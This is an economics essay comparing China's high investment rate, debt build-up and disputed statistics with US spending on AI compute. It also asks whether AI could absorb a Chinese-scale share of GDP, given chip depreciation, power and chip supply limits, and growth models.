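The right response to China's slowdown depends on its cause. *China's Economic Slowdown* (Brandt, Dai and colleagues, 2026) sets out several possible explanations. China may have used up the easiest improvements, or the slowdown in rich countries may have spread to it. Government policy may also be responsible, through the after-effects of the stimulus, the anti-corruption campaign or misguided industrial priorities. China should invest less if the easy improvements are gone, but if bad policy is sending capital to the wrong companies, better policy could make a fairly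 high investment rate worthwhile again.

### Who pays for the losses

Savers covered part of the cost through low deposit rates. China has carried other losses forward as debt, so no one has absorbed them yet.

Suppose a local government borrows 100 million yuan to build an industrial park worth only 60 million. Its accounts list an asset of 100 million, and GDP includes 100 million of investment. Pettis calls this capitalising a loss. Someone eventually has to bear the 40 million loss. Taxpayers can repay the loan, the bank can write it off, or the government can hold down interest rates so that savers pay. GDP growth is higher than it would otherwise be while the loss stays hidden, and lower when the loss is finally absorbed.

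The IMF's *People's Republic of China 2025 Article IV Consultation* (2026), its yearly review of the economy, gives these figures for debt as a percentage of GDP.

| Borrower | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Households | 60.6 | 59.4 |
| Companies (domestic debt) | 108 | 122 |
| Government, official budget | 44.7 | 68.4 |
| Government, including financing vehicles and state investment funds | 97.5 | 126.6 |
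| Total outside the financial sector | 272 | 313 |

Government borrowing grew most. Under the definition Li uses in *Why China's debt keeps climbing while others' have eased*, government debt rose from 59.6 percent of GDP at the end of 2019 to 88.4 percent at the end of 2024. Government debt in Germany, Japan and the United States also jumped during the pandemic but had fallen back somewhat by 2024.

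Rising debt is not always the very strong evidence of bad investment that Pettis considers it. Chinese banks lend mostly for investment, and he argues that debt could not outgrow GDP for long if the projects created more value than they cost. But while a country is building up capital relative to output, its ratio of debt to GDP can rise for many years without any waste. A bridge that costs 100 million yuan and yields 8 million a year may be an excellent investment, but at first it adds 100 million to debt and only 8 million to GDP.

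That defence is weak for the years since 2020. In the calculation above, China's capital-output ratio hardly changed between 2020 and 2025, while debt rose by 41 percent of GDP. Some of the borrowing paid for government deficits instead of new capital. Falling prices also caused much of the rise in the debt ratio. In 2025 debt grew 8.6 percent, but GDP at current prices grew only 3.9 percent because the general price level fell by 1 percent. If prices had risen 2 percent, the debt ratio would have gone up by about 4 points that year instead of 14. However, the IMF partly attributes the falling prices to excess capacity in some industries, so overinvestment may also have raised the debt ratio by lowering prices.

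The IMF concludes that state-led investment has brought technological advances and larger shares of world markets, but also low overall returns, excess supply in some export industries and a build-up of debt. It wants China to reduce industrial policy that does not correct a clear market failure, because subsidies keep labour and capital in less productive companies. It also wants China to reduce local governments' incentive to overinvest and to put financing vehicles that cannot repay their debts through insolvency proceedings. Creditors would then have to accept losses they now postpone.

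Some households have already lost money. Many Chinese families paid for flats before construction, and developers ran out of cash before finishing them. The IMF recommends that the central government spend 5 percent of GDP to protect these buyers, which would shift much of the loss to taxpayers. More than half of private developers are still in financial distress, but very few have closed.

### The decline since 2021

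The IMF puts China's investment rate at 42.7 percent of GDP in 2021, 41.1 percent in 2023 and an estimated 38.8 percent in 2025. The decline came entirely from housing, where investment fell from 12.3 percent of GDP in 2020 to 6.1 percent in 2025, while all other investment rose from 30.0 to 32.7 percent. This fits Pettis's account, in which the government replaced one kind of investment with another.

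In 2026 the decline spread. Xinhua's *China's fixed-asset investment down 8.1 pct in first 10 months* (2026) reports official figures showing that investment in property development fell 21.6 percent from a year earlier, infrastructure 5.1 percent and manufacturing 2.9 percent. Without property, total investment fell 5.1 percent, so property accounts for nearly half of the overall 8.1 percent drop. Pettis wrote in April that infrastructure investment was accelerating, but by October it was down from a year earlier.

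Some kinds of investment still grew. Spending on equipment and tools rose 8.9 percent, investment in integrated circuit factories 13.8 percent, and investment in information services 20.5 percent.

### Why two official series disagree

These figures come from fixed-asset investment, a monthly series that differs from the gross capital formation used to calculate the investment rate. Fixed-asset investment includes purchases of land, used machinery and existing buildings, which do not add to the country's capital. It leaves out small projects and changes in inventories. Bai, Hsieh and Qian explain that the statistics bureau calculates fixed capital formation by subtracting purchases of existing assets from fixed-asset investment and adding small projects. In 2005 fixed-asset investment was just under 50 percent of GDP, while fixed capital formation was 42 percent.

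In 2025 fixed-asset investment and capital formation began to move in opposite directions. Fixed-asset investment fell about 8 percent in the third quarter, but capital formation still added 0.9 percentage points to growth, according to the GDP figures. In Rhodium Group's *China's Economy* (2025), Rosen, Wright and colleagues say this makes no sense. They estimate that investment subtracted 0.7 to 1.2 points from growth in 2025, and that GDP grew only 2.5 to 3.0 percent instead of about 5 percent.

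Land explains part of the disagreement. If land makes up a tenth of fixed-asset investment and land purchases fall by 30 percent, the series drops 3 percent even if construction doesn't change. But developers buy much of the land, and in 2026 fixed-asset investment fell substantially even outside property. Rosen and colleagues also doubt that different definitions can explain the whole gap.

Another possibility is that the monthly series used to be too high. Rosen and colleagues point out that it failed to reflect the property collapse after 2021. If local officials have since stopped reporting investment that never took place, the recorded fall in 2025 and 2026 partly corrects earlier errors, and actual investment fell by less. This would explain part of the gap, but it would not mean the GDP figures are right, because they rely on much of the same information.

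The statistics bureau has not explained why the fall in fixed-asset investment hardly appears in GDP. Its spokesperson, Fu Linghui, attributed the decline in 2026 to a new stage of economic development and to industrial restructuring, and asked people to pay more attention to the quality of investment. In 2025 the bureau emphasised the property downturn and low company profits. These are plausible reasons for investment to fall, but they make it harder to explain why capital formation would still be growing.

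Rhodium Group calculates that China's real GDP in 2025 was about 11 percent lower than the official figure, mostly because investment was overstated. If the entire 11 percent came out of investment, investment would fall from 38.8 to about 28 yuan per 100 yuan of official GDP, or 31 percent of the corrected GDP. This is a rough lower bound on Rhodium's figures, since part of the correction falls outside investment. Rhodium's case also depends partly on its own estimates of investment and on the argument that no economy has ever grown 5 percent a year through years of falling prices. The other evidence it cites supports a decline of some kind. Builders started over 75 percent less new property in 2025 than at the peak in early 2021, and credit grew at record low rates.

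The dispute matters more for 2026. In February the IMF forecast an investment rate of 38.4 percent for that year. If capital formation instead falls as fast as fixed-asset investment did up to October, and GDP at current prices grows 3.8 percent as the IMF expected, the rate will drop to about 34 percent. It would then have fallen more than four percentage points in one year, compared with less than eight over the previous fourteen years.

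Chinese household spending has not grown enough to make up for the fall in investment, so more of the country's output goes abroad. The current account surplus rose from 1.4 percent of GDP in 2023 to 3.3 percent in 2025, and Rhodium estimates that net exports provided more than half of growth in 2025. Other countries may not accept ever larger Chinese surpluses, and the IMF expects exports to contribute less to growth in future.

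## AI compute as one short-lived part of investment

AI compute is only one part of a country's total investment, and most spending on it goes to chips that lose much of their value within a few years. To compare it with investment in high-investment economies, we need to know how much those economies spent on individual kinds of assets and how long those assets lasted.

### How much goes into AI compute now

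In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts US spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment at an annual rate of about $840 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Because that total includes office computers and broadcasting equipment, Furman also counts only the spending above its 2015–2022 trend, which came to 1.3 percent of GDP and was on course to reach 1.6 percent by the end of the year.

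Epoch AI uses nearly the same method, but makes its own estimate for networking because the official series also covers telecoms networks. The method counts any unusual upgrade of office computers as AI and misses AI servers that companies bought in place of ordinary ones. The true share probably lies between 1.3 and 2.5 percent of GDP, plus a little for power supply, which neither of Furman's figures includes.

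Forecasts are much higher. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that the United States would invest $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of GDP a year, if companies complete data centres with 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032 and keep working on projects that open later. Since spending in 2025 and 2026 was well below that average, it would have to average more than 4 percent of GDP from 2027 to 2032.

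Such forecasts change quickly. In a March 2026 draft, Van Nieuwerburgh had expected $8.2 trillion and 2.8 percent of GDP. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) reported forecasts that US data-centre spending would rise from 0.5 percent of GDP to between 0.8 and 1.3 percent within five years. Spending reached the top of that range by the third quarter, on Furman's somewhat different measure.

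Other widely quoted figures come from company accounts. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together spent $412 billion on capital equipment and buildings in 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh expects them to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, which would exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports forecasts by the research firm TrendForce that also cover ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu.

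The research firm TS Lombard forecasts that the world will spend $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, with more than 80 percent of it in the United States (Roeloffs 2026, *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says*).

The table compares these figures. The world shares assume that world GDP is about $120 trillion in 2026 and grows 5 percent in 2027.

| What the figure covers | Period | Amount | Share of GDP |
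| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US data centres and all computers and communications equipment (Furman) | Q3 2026, annual rate | $840 billion | 2.5% of US GDP |
| The part of this above trend (Furman) | Q3 2026, annual rate | about $430 billion | 1.3% of US GDP |
| US AI infrastructure (TS Lombard) | 2026 | over $640 billion | 2% of US GDP |
| US data centres, chips and power supply (Van Nieuwerburgh) | Average, 2025–32 | $1.3 trillion | 3.6% of US GDP |
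| All capital spending by five US companies | 2026 | over $800 billion | 0.7% of world GDP |
| All capital spending by nine US and Chinese companies (TrendForce) | 2026 | $957 billion | 0.8% of world GDP |
| The same nine companies (TrendForce) | 2027 | over $1.5 trillion | 1.2% of world GDP |

### Why company spending is not a share of US GDP

People often divide the five companies' spending by US GDP. Wachter and Wachter (2026) do this in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* and get 2.4 percent for 2026 and 3.4 percent for 2027. They warn that these shares are approximate because the companies report worldwide totals.

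A data centre that Microsoft builds in Sweden counts as Swedish investment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports estimates that about half of the world's data-centre capacity is in the United States. Epoch AI assumes a US share of 70 percent for networking equipment, based on where the large cloud companies spend. If 50 to 70 percent of the $800 billion is invested in the United States, that is 1.2 to 1.7 percent of US GDP, close to Furman's above-trend figure.

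Company accounts also include items unrelated to AI. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) point out in *The AI Buildout and the Economy* that servers and networking equipment made up only about a third of the cost of Amazon's property and equipment at the end of 2025. Much of the rest was warehouses and logistics. The totals also include land, which does not count as investment in the national accounts.

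These totals leave out some spending. The cloud companies increasingly lease data centres, and the developers who build them record the cost. Wachter and Wachter estimate that xAI and four smaller companies that own AI data centres spent another $38 billion in 2025. They put the 2025 spending of the five companies in these totals at $381 billion instead of $412 billion, largely because they count Microsoft's and Oracle's spending over financial years that end in the middle of the calendar year.

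### What imported chips do to the accounts

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but factories in Asia make most of them, and workers in Mexico, Vietnam and elsewhere assemble many of the servers. Furman assumes that imports make up 75 percent of additional US AI investment, including about 90 percent of the computers and 10 percent of the construction.

An imported server adds to investment but not to GDP, so AI can take a rising share of investment while adding little to US output. In the third quarter of 2026, spending on computers and software added about as much to GDP growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, Furman estimates that the AI buildout had raised GDP by only 0.3 percent by then, excluding the effects of the stock market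 boom.

The United States still has to pay for the imports, and it does not appear to have borrowed much more abroad to do so. Furman finds that the overall trade balance has hardly changed, because the deficit in AI equipment grew while the rest of the deficit shrank. Some of the resources came from other investment. Private investment outside data centres, computers and communications equipment fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent, which offset about half of the rise in AI spending.

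AI caused only part of this fall. Factory construction dropped 22 percent in a year, but it had been unusually high after the government began subsidising chip plants in 2022. Higher interest rates also held back housing, and AI spending was only one reason rates were higher.

McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)* finds that US data-centre investment tripled in the three years after ChatGPT's launch, while total productive investment stayed flat as a share of GDP. The total may now be rising, as Furman's figures imply that private investment reached about 18.6 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, up from 17.8 percent in 2025. That increase is still far smaller than the economy-wide shift in spending that took place in China or Singapore.

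### How much past economies put into one kind of asset

China invested 13 percent of GDP in housing in 2015–19 and 17 percent in public projects, most of them infrastructure, according to the Lowy Institute. Kenneth Rogoff and Yuanchen Yang put property at close to 29 percent of GDP in the mid-2010s, but they also count property services and the industries that supply builders, such as cement and steel. Their estimate measures how much of the economy depended on property, so the 13 percent is the right figure to compare with AI investment.

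In the early 1980s, Soviet industry received a little over a third of all investment, and nearly nine tenths of that went to heavy industry. Fixed investment was about 29 percent of output, so we estimate that heavy industry received roughly 9 percent of output. Energy received 39 percent of industrial investment, on Allen's figures, or about 4 percent of output.

The table adds these figures to earlier infrastructure booms. The US figures before AI come from Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft.

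| Asset | Economy and period | Annual investment, share of output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public investment, mostly infrastructure | China, 2015–19 | 17% |
| Housing | China, 2015–19 | 13% |
| Heavy industry | Soviet Union, early 1980s | about 9% |
| Housing | South Korea, 1976–80 | 7% |
| Energy production | Soviet Union, mid-1980s | about 4% |
| Railways | Britain, 1841–50 | about 4% |
| Railways | United States, 1865–90 | 2.4% |
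| Interstate highways | United States, 1956–73 | 1.6% |
| Electrification | United States, 1905–25 | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre | United States, 1996–2003 | 0.8% |
| AI compute | United States, Q3 2026 | 1.3–2.5% |
| AI compute, forecast | United States, 2025–32 | 3.6% |

The highest shares are for broad categories. Chinese infrastructure includes metros, power grids, dams and schools, and heavy industry ranges from coal mines to tractor factories. Housing is more uniform, but thousands of local builders can supply it at once from common materials. The narrower categories, railways and energy, reached about 4 percent, close to the forecast for AI.

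Aldasoro and colleagues find that Japan's commercial property boom of the 1980s and Australia's mining boom of 2005–12 each raised investment, relative to GDP, more than five times as much as AI had in the United States by mid-2025. AI had added about 1 percent of GDP, so these booms each added more than 5 percent. They are useful precedents because both happened in rich economies. However, the Japanese figure covers all private investment except housing, and Japan's boom ended in a long slump. Australia's mines mainly served foreign customers, especially China.

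An economy does not seem to need a high investment rate to put a large share of its output into one asset. Britain invested only about 10 percent of its output in the 1830s, according to the figures John Ross uses. If it invested a similar share in the 1840s, railways took about two fifths of that investment. The Soviet Union invested three times as large a share of its output, but it put about the same share of output into energy as Britain did into railways. Chinese housing received 29 percent of the country's investment, or 13 percent of GDP. For AI to reach 13 percent of GDP in the United States, it would need about 60 percent of what the country invested in 2025.

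### China invests more overall but less in AI

China invests nearly twice as large a share of its GDP as the United States but spends a smaller share on AI. TS Lombard expects worldwide AI spending of $800 billion in 2026. If the United States accounts for more than 80 percent of that, all other countries together spend less than $160 billion. Even if China did all of that remaining spending, it would equal only 0.8 percent of China's GDP of about $20 trillion, compared with 2 percent in the United States.

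Company figures give a similar upper limit. Subtracting the five US companies' $800 billion from TrendForce's $957 billion leaves at most $157 billion for the four Chinese companies. This omits spending by Chinese telecoms companies and local governments, but they would have to spend more than the four companies combined for China to reach the roughly $400 billion needed to match the US share.

Supply explains part of the difference. US export controls keep Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, and they might spend more if they could buy them. The United States also builds data centres to serve customers abroad. Carpinelli and colleagues report that US exports of computer services, which include cloud services, reached an annual rate of $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025.

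A country can host far more computing than its own residents use, just as Australia mined far more iron ore than it needed. The US share is therefore a poor guide to what every country could invest in AI at once. The nine companies' spending is less than 1 percent of world GDP.

The policies that held down Chinese consumption left more resources for investment but did not determine how much of that investment went into computing. American technology companies had large profits and expected AI to bring in more, so they could raise their spending quickly even though the country's overall investment rate was ordinary.

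### How much capital a given share of GDP sustains

The earlier formula for keeping capital in step with output also works for one kind of asset. Rearranged, it gives the stock that steady investment can sustain:

stock ÷ GDP = investment share ÷ (growth rate + depreciation rate)

Suppose a country spends 10 percent of GDP every year on an asset and its economy grows 3 percent a year. If the asset loses 25 percent of its value a year, as we assume here for chips, the stock settles at 10 ÷ (25 + 3), or 36 percent of GDP. If it loses 2 percent a year, as housing roughly does, the stock settles at 10 ÷ (2 + 3), or 200 percent of GDP. By giving up the same amount of consumption each year, the country can maintain a stock of housing worth more than five times as much as a stock of chips.

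Most spending on a short-lived asset replaces what has lost its value. In the chip example, replacement takes 25 ÷ 28, or 89 percent, of spending, compared with 40 percent for housing. The asset manager Research Affiliates similarly finds that more than four fifths of AI spending goes to replacement if chips have an economic life of two years.

A stock of chips with a small dollar value can still do a lot of computing, because each dollar buys more as chips improve. If the price of computing falls 25 percent a year and the value of the stock grows 3 percent, computing capacity grows 37 percent a year. There is no comparable gain in housing. This rapid improvement is also the main reason chips are short-lived, since old chips lose their value as better ones replace them.

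### How long AI chips last

AI chips rarely wear out within six years. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, reports that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services retired older Nvidia chips seven to nine years after their launch, while the chips still worked. At one US research centre, operators replaced 0.36 percent of their A100 chips and 0.82 percent of their newer H100 chips a year. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) reports that operators of a French supercomputer use its chips intensively for five to six years and then move them to lighter work for several more.

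Companies decide how quickly to write off their equipment. Around 2020, the large cloud companies began extending the assumed life of their servers from as little as three years to about six, according to Advisor Perspectives (2025). Meta adopted 5.5 years in January 2025. A longer assumed life spreads the cost over more years and so raises reported profits now.

The investor Michael Burry thinks the largest technology companies depreciate their chips over too many years. Rajgopal (2026), in *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, cites his estimate that they will understate depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replies that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Rajgopal argues that the accounting could be wrong even if old chips still work, because a chip can run well long after a newer one can do the same work for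 much less money.

The formula uses the loss of economic value, and prices are better evidence of this than breakdowns are. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) collected second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips. By March 2026 the A100, launched in May 2020, had lost 84 percent of its original price, and the V100, launched in May 2018, had lost 99 percent. That implies average losses of about 27 percent a year for the A100 and 48 percent for the V100, though both chips lost value faster as they aged.

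Rents have fallen more slowly. Zeoli reports that an A100 cost $4.10 an hour to rent in 2020 and between $1.02 and $1.58 six years later. Running one costs about 40 cents an hour, so the owner's hourly income net of that cost fell by 17 to 26 percent a year.

A chip's rent depends on demand as well as age. The price of a one-year H100 contract fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then rose to $2.35 by March 2026 as companies ran short of computing power. A shortage can therefore raise the value of an old chip for a while, and a glut would quickly lower it.

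The official write-off periods imply faster depreciation than they may seem to. If a company buys the same amount of equipment every year and writes each purchase off evenly over six years, its equipment is on average half written off, so the yearly charge is about a third of the remaining value. The table applies the same reasoning to power equipment with a 25-year life and shows what spending 10 percent of GDP a year would sustain with growth of 3 percent.

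| Value lost each year | Example | Stock, share of GDP | Share of spending that is replacement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 48% | Resale prices of the V100 | 20% | 94% |
| 33% | Servers written off over six years | 28% | 92% |
| 25% | Roughly the resale prices of the A100 | 36% | 89% |
| 8% | Power equipment written off over 25 years | 91% | 73% |
| 2% | Housing | 200% | 40% |

The dispute over how long chips last matters much more to shareholders than to the comparison with China. Even if chips lose only 17 percent of their value a year, the most optimistic reading of rents, the spending would sustain a stock of chips worth only 50 percent of GDP, a quarter of what it would sustain in housing.

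Investment in AI compute can be profitable even though the equipment is short-lived. An asset that loses 25 percent of its value each year must bring in 35 cents a year per dollar of capital, after running costs, to earn 10 percent a year after depreciation. Recent AI chips have earned far more. Carpinelli and colleagues calculate that a rack of 72 advanced chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building, and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year at cloud companies' published prices. At full use, it would pay for itself within about a year. But large customers negotiate lower prices, and rents this far above cost encourage companies to build more data centres, which will tend to lower rents.

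### Chips, buildings and power

AI investment pays for buildings and power connections as well as chips. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt campus at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion pays for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the buildings and their cooling and electrical systems, and $0.4 billion for connections to the power supply. Computing equipment, which lasts a few years, is about two thirds of the total. Aldasoro and colleagues use three quarters as a rule of thumb for this share.

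The rest of AI investment, such as buildings and power equipment, lasts longer. The French supercomputer's operators expect their cooling system to last 20 years and their power equipment 25. If two thirds of AI investment loses 25 percent of its value a year and one third loses 8 percent, spending 10 percent of GDP sustains a stock of about 54 percent of GDP, compared with 36 percent if all of it lost 25 percent a year. Buildings and power equipment make up more than half of this stock, though they take a third of the spending.

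This assumes that old buildings can house new chips. A rack of ordinary servers often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, while current AI racks can draw well over 100 and increasingly need liquid cooling. Van Nieuwerburgh points out that many existing data centres would need extensive rebuilding to house these racks. If obsolescence cut the value of buildings and power equipment by 15 percent a year, the stock would be about 42 percent of GDP.

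### What happens when spending stops doubling

The United States is far from the steady state that the formula describes. *Measuring the AI Economy* estimates that US spending on AI compute grew by more than 140 percent in both 2024 and 2025. When spending grows this fast, nearly all the equipment is new, so companies have little to replace.

Suppose spending on chips has been doubling every year and chips lose 25 percent of their value a year. Replacement takes 20 percent of the money, and the other 80 percent enlarges the stock. If spending growth then slows to 3 percent a year, in line with the economy, replacement takes about half of the money after two years and three quarters after five. A country could therefore keep spending the same large share of GDP on AI while less and less of that money increased the value of its chip stock.

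If companies stopped buying chips, the stock of chips would have only 24 percent of its value left after five years, while a country that stopped building homes over the same period would still have 90 percent of its housing.

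## Does a 40 percent investment rate show how much could go to AI?

Aschenbrenner listed China's investment rate among several precedents and used it mainly to argue that $1 trillion a year for AI was possible. To conclude that AI could receive a share of output on the Chinese scale, we would need to establish five claims:

1. Economies have invested about 40 percent of GDP for long periods.
2. A rich market democracy could do the same.
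3. The difference between its present investment rate and 40 percent could all go to AI compute.
4. AI compute would still earn enough at that scale to be worth buying.
5. The spending could last as long as AI developers needed it.

China's record establishes the claim about past economies, and Singapore's supports it. Neither country was among the world's richest when its investment rate passed 40 percent, so the other claims need separate evidence.

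### Could a rich democracy invest 40 percent?

Democracies have invested close to 40 percent of GDP. Japan invested 38 percent in 1973, and South Korea 39 percent in 1996, nine years after it returned to free presidential elections. Both were still catching up with richer countries. Norway, which was richer, invested around 30 percent for decades.

US defence spending peaked at roughly 40 percent of GDP during the Second World War. Situational Awareness puts US wartime borrowing at over 60 percent of GDP, which would be more than $17 trillion today. That total covers the whole war, and averages about 15 percent of GDP a year over four years. The government also rationed goods and controlled prices, and it could draw on workers and factories that the Depression had left idle. The war shows what a rich democracy can do for a few years in an emergency, but it is weak evidence of what one could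 do in peacetime.

In peacetime, households would have to accept a large fall in consumption. If the United States raised its investment rate from 21.4 to 40 percent of GDP and its trade deficit stayed at 3 percent, household and government consumption would fall from 81.6 to 63 percent of GDP, a cut of 23 percent if output didn't change. The table shows how long consumption would take to return to its starting level if the whole change happened at once.

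| Annual growth of output | Years until consumption recovers |
| --- | --- |
| 2.1% (United States, 2025) | 12.4 |
| 4.3% (United States, third quarter of 2026) | 6.1 |
| 8% | 3.4 |
| 20% | 1.4 |

China could raise its investment rate without lowering consumption because its growth was at the fast end of the range in this table. It could also direct bank lending and hold down what savers earned. The United States has neither rapid catch-up growth nor these controls, but it has very profitable companies and easy access to foreign money.

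Foreign money could cover part of the increase. Thailand's current account deficit reached about 8 percent of GDP before its crisis. If the US deficit rose from 3 to 8 percent of GDP, foreigners would supply another $1.5 trillion a year. Covering the whole increase from abroad would take $5.7 trillion a year, about 6 percent of the rest of the world's output. There are slight signs of more foreign financing. According to Econbrowser, the monthly US goods deficit widened from $135.1 billion in September 2026 to $149.5 billion in October, as imports of capital goods and industrial supplies rose.

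Companies can also invest their profits, which doesn't require households to save. BEA reports that US corporate profits rose by $206 billion, at an annual rate, in the third quarter of 2026. If profits rose that much every quarter and companies invested the entire increase, annual investment would be $5.7 trillion higher after seven years. Companies could raise investment faster by borrowing, but they would then compete with home buyers and other businesses for funds.

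An AI boom makes it harder to raise saving because rising share prices encourage people to spend. Furman estimates that the AI buildout and the stock market boom together raised US GDP by about 0.6 percent, twice the effect of the buildout alone. The economy was already near full employment, so the extra demand pushed up interest rates.

The second is that people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save now. Wachter and Wachter avoid this problem in their main model by assuming that global investors supply as much capital as AI companies want at a fixed rate of return. In a separate calculation, they let returns adjust. With moderate risk aversion, the safe interest rate rises from 3.6 to 4.2 percent once AI dominates the economy, and the extra return investors demand for holding risky assets rises from 0.4 to 3.5 percent. Together, these increases would raise the cost of capital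 by almost four percentage points.

An investment rate of 30 percent therefore seems possible for a rich democracy in peacetime. No such country has sustained 40 percent, and the United States would probably need much faster growth or a national emergency to do so.

### How much money the gap contains

In 2025, the United States invested $6.6 trillion. Investing 40 percent of GDP would have meant $12.3 trillion, a difference of $5.7 trillion, or 18.6 percent of GDP. Aschenbrenner's figure of $11 trillion is about twice that difference because it counts all investment at China's rate. More than half of his figure is investment the United States already makes in homes, roads, factories and equipment.

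Subtracting only private fixed investment from 40 percent of GDP also overstates the gap, because it omits inventories and government investment. Wachter and Wachter project US GDP of about $31.5 trillion and private fixed investment of about $5.5 trillion for 2026. Forty percent of that GDP is about $12.6 trillion, so the gap would be about $7.1 trillion by this method.

If AI received the whole $5.7 trillion on top of its present 1.3 to 2.5 percent of GDP, it would get about a fifth of US output. In China, housing was the largest kind of investment, at 13 percent of GDP, and narrower categories such as railways reached about 4 percent. Both the total investment rate and the share going to one kind of asset would therefore be unprecedented in a rich country.

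### Taking the money from other investment

AI spending can also grow without a high national investment rate if it displaces other investment, as has partly happened so far, according to McKinsey's and Furman's figures. If AI spending rises from 2.5 to 10 percent of GDP and cuts elsewhere continue to offset about half of the increase, other investment falls by almost 4 points and total investment rises by the same amount, to between 25 and 26 percent of GDP. That is close to the US peak of 25.1 percent in 1979, so AI spending could reach a tenth of GDP with a national investment rate far below China's.

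Displacing other investment becomes damaging beyond that point. If AI spending displaced another 4.9 points of GDP, equal to all US net investment in 2025, the rest of the capital stock would roughly stop growing. If it displaced 10 points, the rest would shrink by about 5 percent of GDP a year. With a capital stock worth three times GDP, the value of homes, roads and factories would fall by 1.7 percent a year.

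Economic models of AI produce the same shift. In *GATE*, Epoch AI's growth model, much of the money for chips and data centres comes from conventional capital. In *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, a highly profitable AI sector initially attracts so much investment that capital in the rest of the economy shrinks.

### Chips and electricity

Money can't buy more computing than chipmakers and power companies can supply. In 2024, Aschenbrenner estimated what his forecast of world AI investment would require, and compared the chips needed with the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips.

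| Year | World AI investment | Power needed, share of US electricity production | Chips needed, share of TSMC's leading-edge capacity in 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | $150 billion | 1–2% | 5–10% |
| 2026 | $500 billion | 5% | 25% |
| 2028 | $2 trillion | 20% | 100% |
| 2030 | $8 trillion | 100% | 400% |

Spending has so far exceeded this forecast, at about $800 billion worldwide in 2026. By the same proportions, $6 trillion a year would require about three quarters of US electricity production and three times TSMC's 2024 capacity. Aschenbrenner thought both were achievable. He estimated that 100 gigawatts of gas power plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build, and that the new chip factories and related plants could cost over $1 trillion. But TSMC had taken five years to double its capacity and would have to expand at least twice as fast.

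It is harder to shorten construction than to buy more equipment. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre usually takes one to two years to build, a very large power plant two to three, and a new advanced chip factory four to five. If demand for chips doubles every year, a company that starts a factory today has to plan for demand 16 to 32 times as large when it opens. A chipmaker that overestimates demand is left with a factory it can't fully use, so it has good reason to expand more cautiously than its customers would like.

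When supply lags, part of any extra spending goes into higher prices. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) finds that prices have already risen for memory chips and other direct inputs to data centres. AI's share of GDP can then rise faster than the amount of computing the money buys.

*GATE* represents this with adjustment costs. For ordinary capital, the formula is:

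total cost = new capital + a × (new capital)² ÷ (2 × existing capital)

Here *a* sets how much investing quickly raises costs. If *a* is 1, adding a tenth to the stock in a year costs 5 percent more than the basic price, and doubling the stock costs 50 percent more. The model applies a similar penalty to compute.

### Why returns might hold up

Soviet planners ran out of workers for their new machines, and the return on capital collapsed. The best argument that AI investment would avoid this is that compute can supply labor as well as capital.

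GATE's production function shows how this would work:

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

Y is output, A is productivity, K is ordinary capital and F is land and other resources that nobody can produce. T is labour of all kinds, including AI systems doing tasks that people used to do. The exponents α and μ are the income shares of capital and land.

Without AI, investment can increase only capital, K. If capital's share, α, is one third, doubling K raises output by 26 percent. If AI can do every task, investment in compute also increases the workforce, T. With a land share of 5 percent, doubling both ordinary capital and a mostly digital workforce raises output by 93 percent. Returns hardly diminish because investment can now increase almost every input to production.

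The consumption-maximising investment rate equals the income share of everything that people can accumulate, so in this example it would rise from 33 to 95 percent. The socially optimal rate would rise as well. Suppose nothing is in fixed supply, each dollar of compute and other capital yields 40 cents a year, and 15 cents of its value is lost to depreciation. A society that discounts future well-being by 2 percent a year, and for which θ is 2 as in the earlier examples, would choose to grow 11.5 percent a year:

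growth rate = (40 − 15 − 2) ÷ 2 = 11.5 percent

investment rate = (11.5 + 15) ÷ 40 = 66 percent

In the earlier example, faster productivity growth led people to save less because they would become rich anyway. Here they become rich only if they invest, so a very high investment rate makes sense. China's 40 percent would then be too low to serve as an upper limit.

### What happens before AI can do everything

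The tasks that people still have to do limit output. GATE combines tasks with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6, so doing far more of one task only partly makes up for doing little of another. The table shows how much total effective labour can increase if AI does an unlimited amount of the automated tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Largest possible increase if workers move to the remaining tasks | Largest possible increase if they cannot move |
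| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold |
| 50% | 5.8-fold | 2.9-fold |
| 90% | 345-fold | 35-fold |

These figures explain why GATE produces very fast growth well before full automation. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI has automated 30 percent of tasks. But an economy that stayed at 30 percent automation would soon run into diminishing returns, because no amount of compute could raise effective labour more than 2.5-fold.

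The return on a huge compute investment therefore depends on whether more compute also makes more tasks automatable. GATE assumes that every task becomes automatable once developers have enough compute and good enough algorithms, so in the model, spending on training removes the bottlenecks that would otherwise lower returns.

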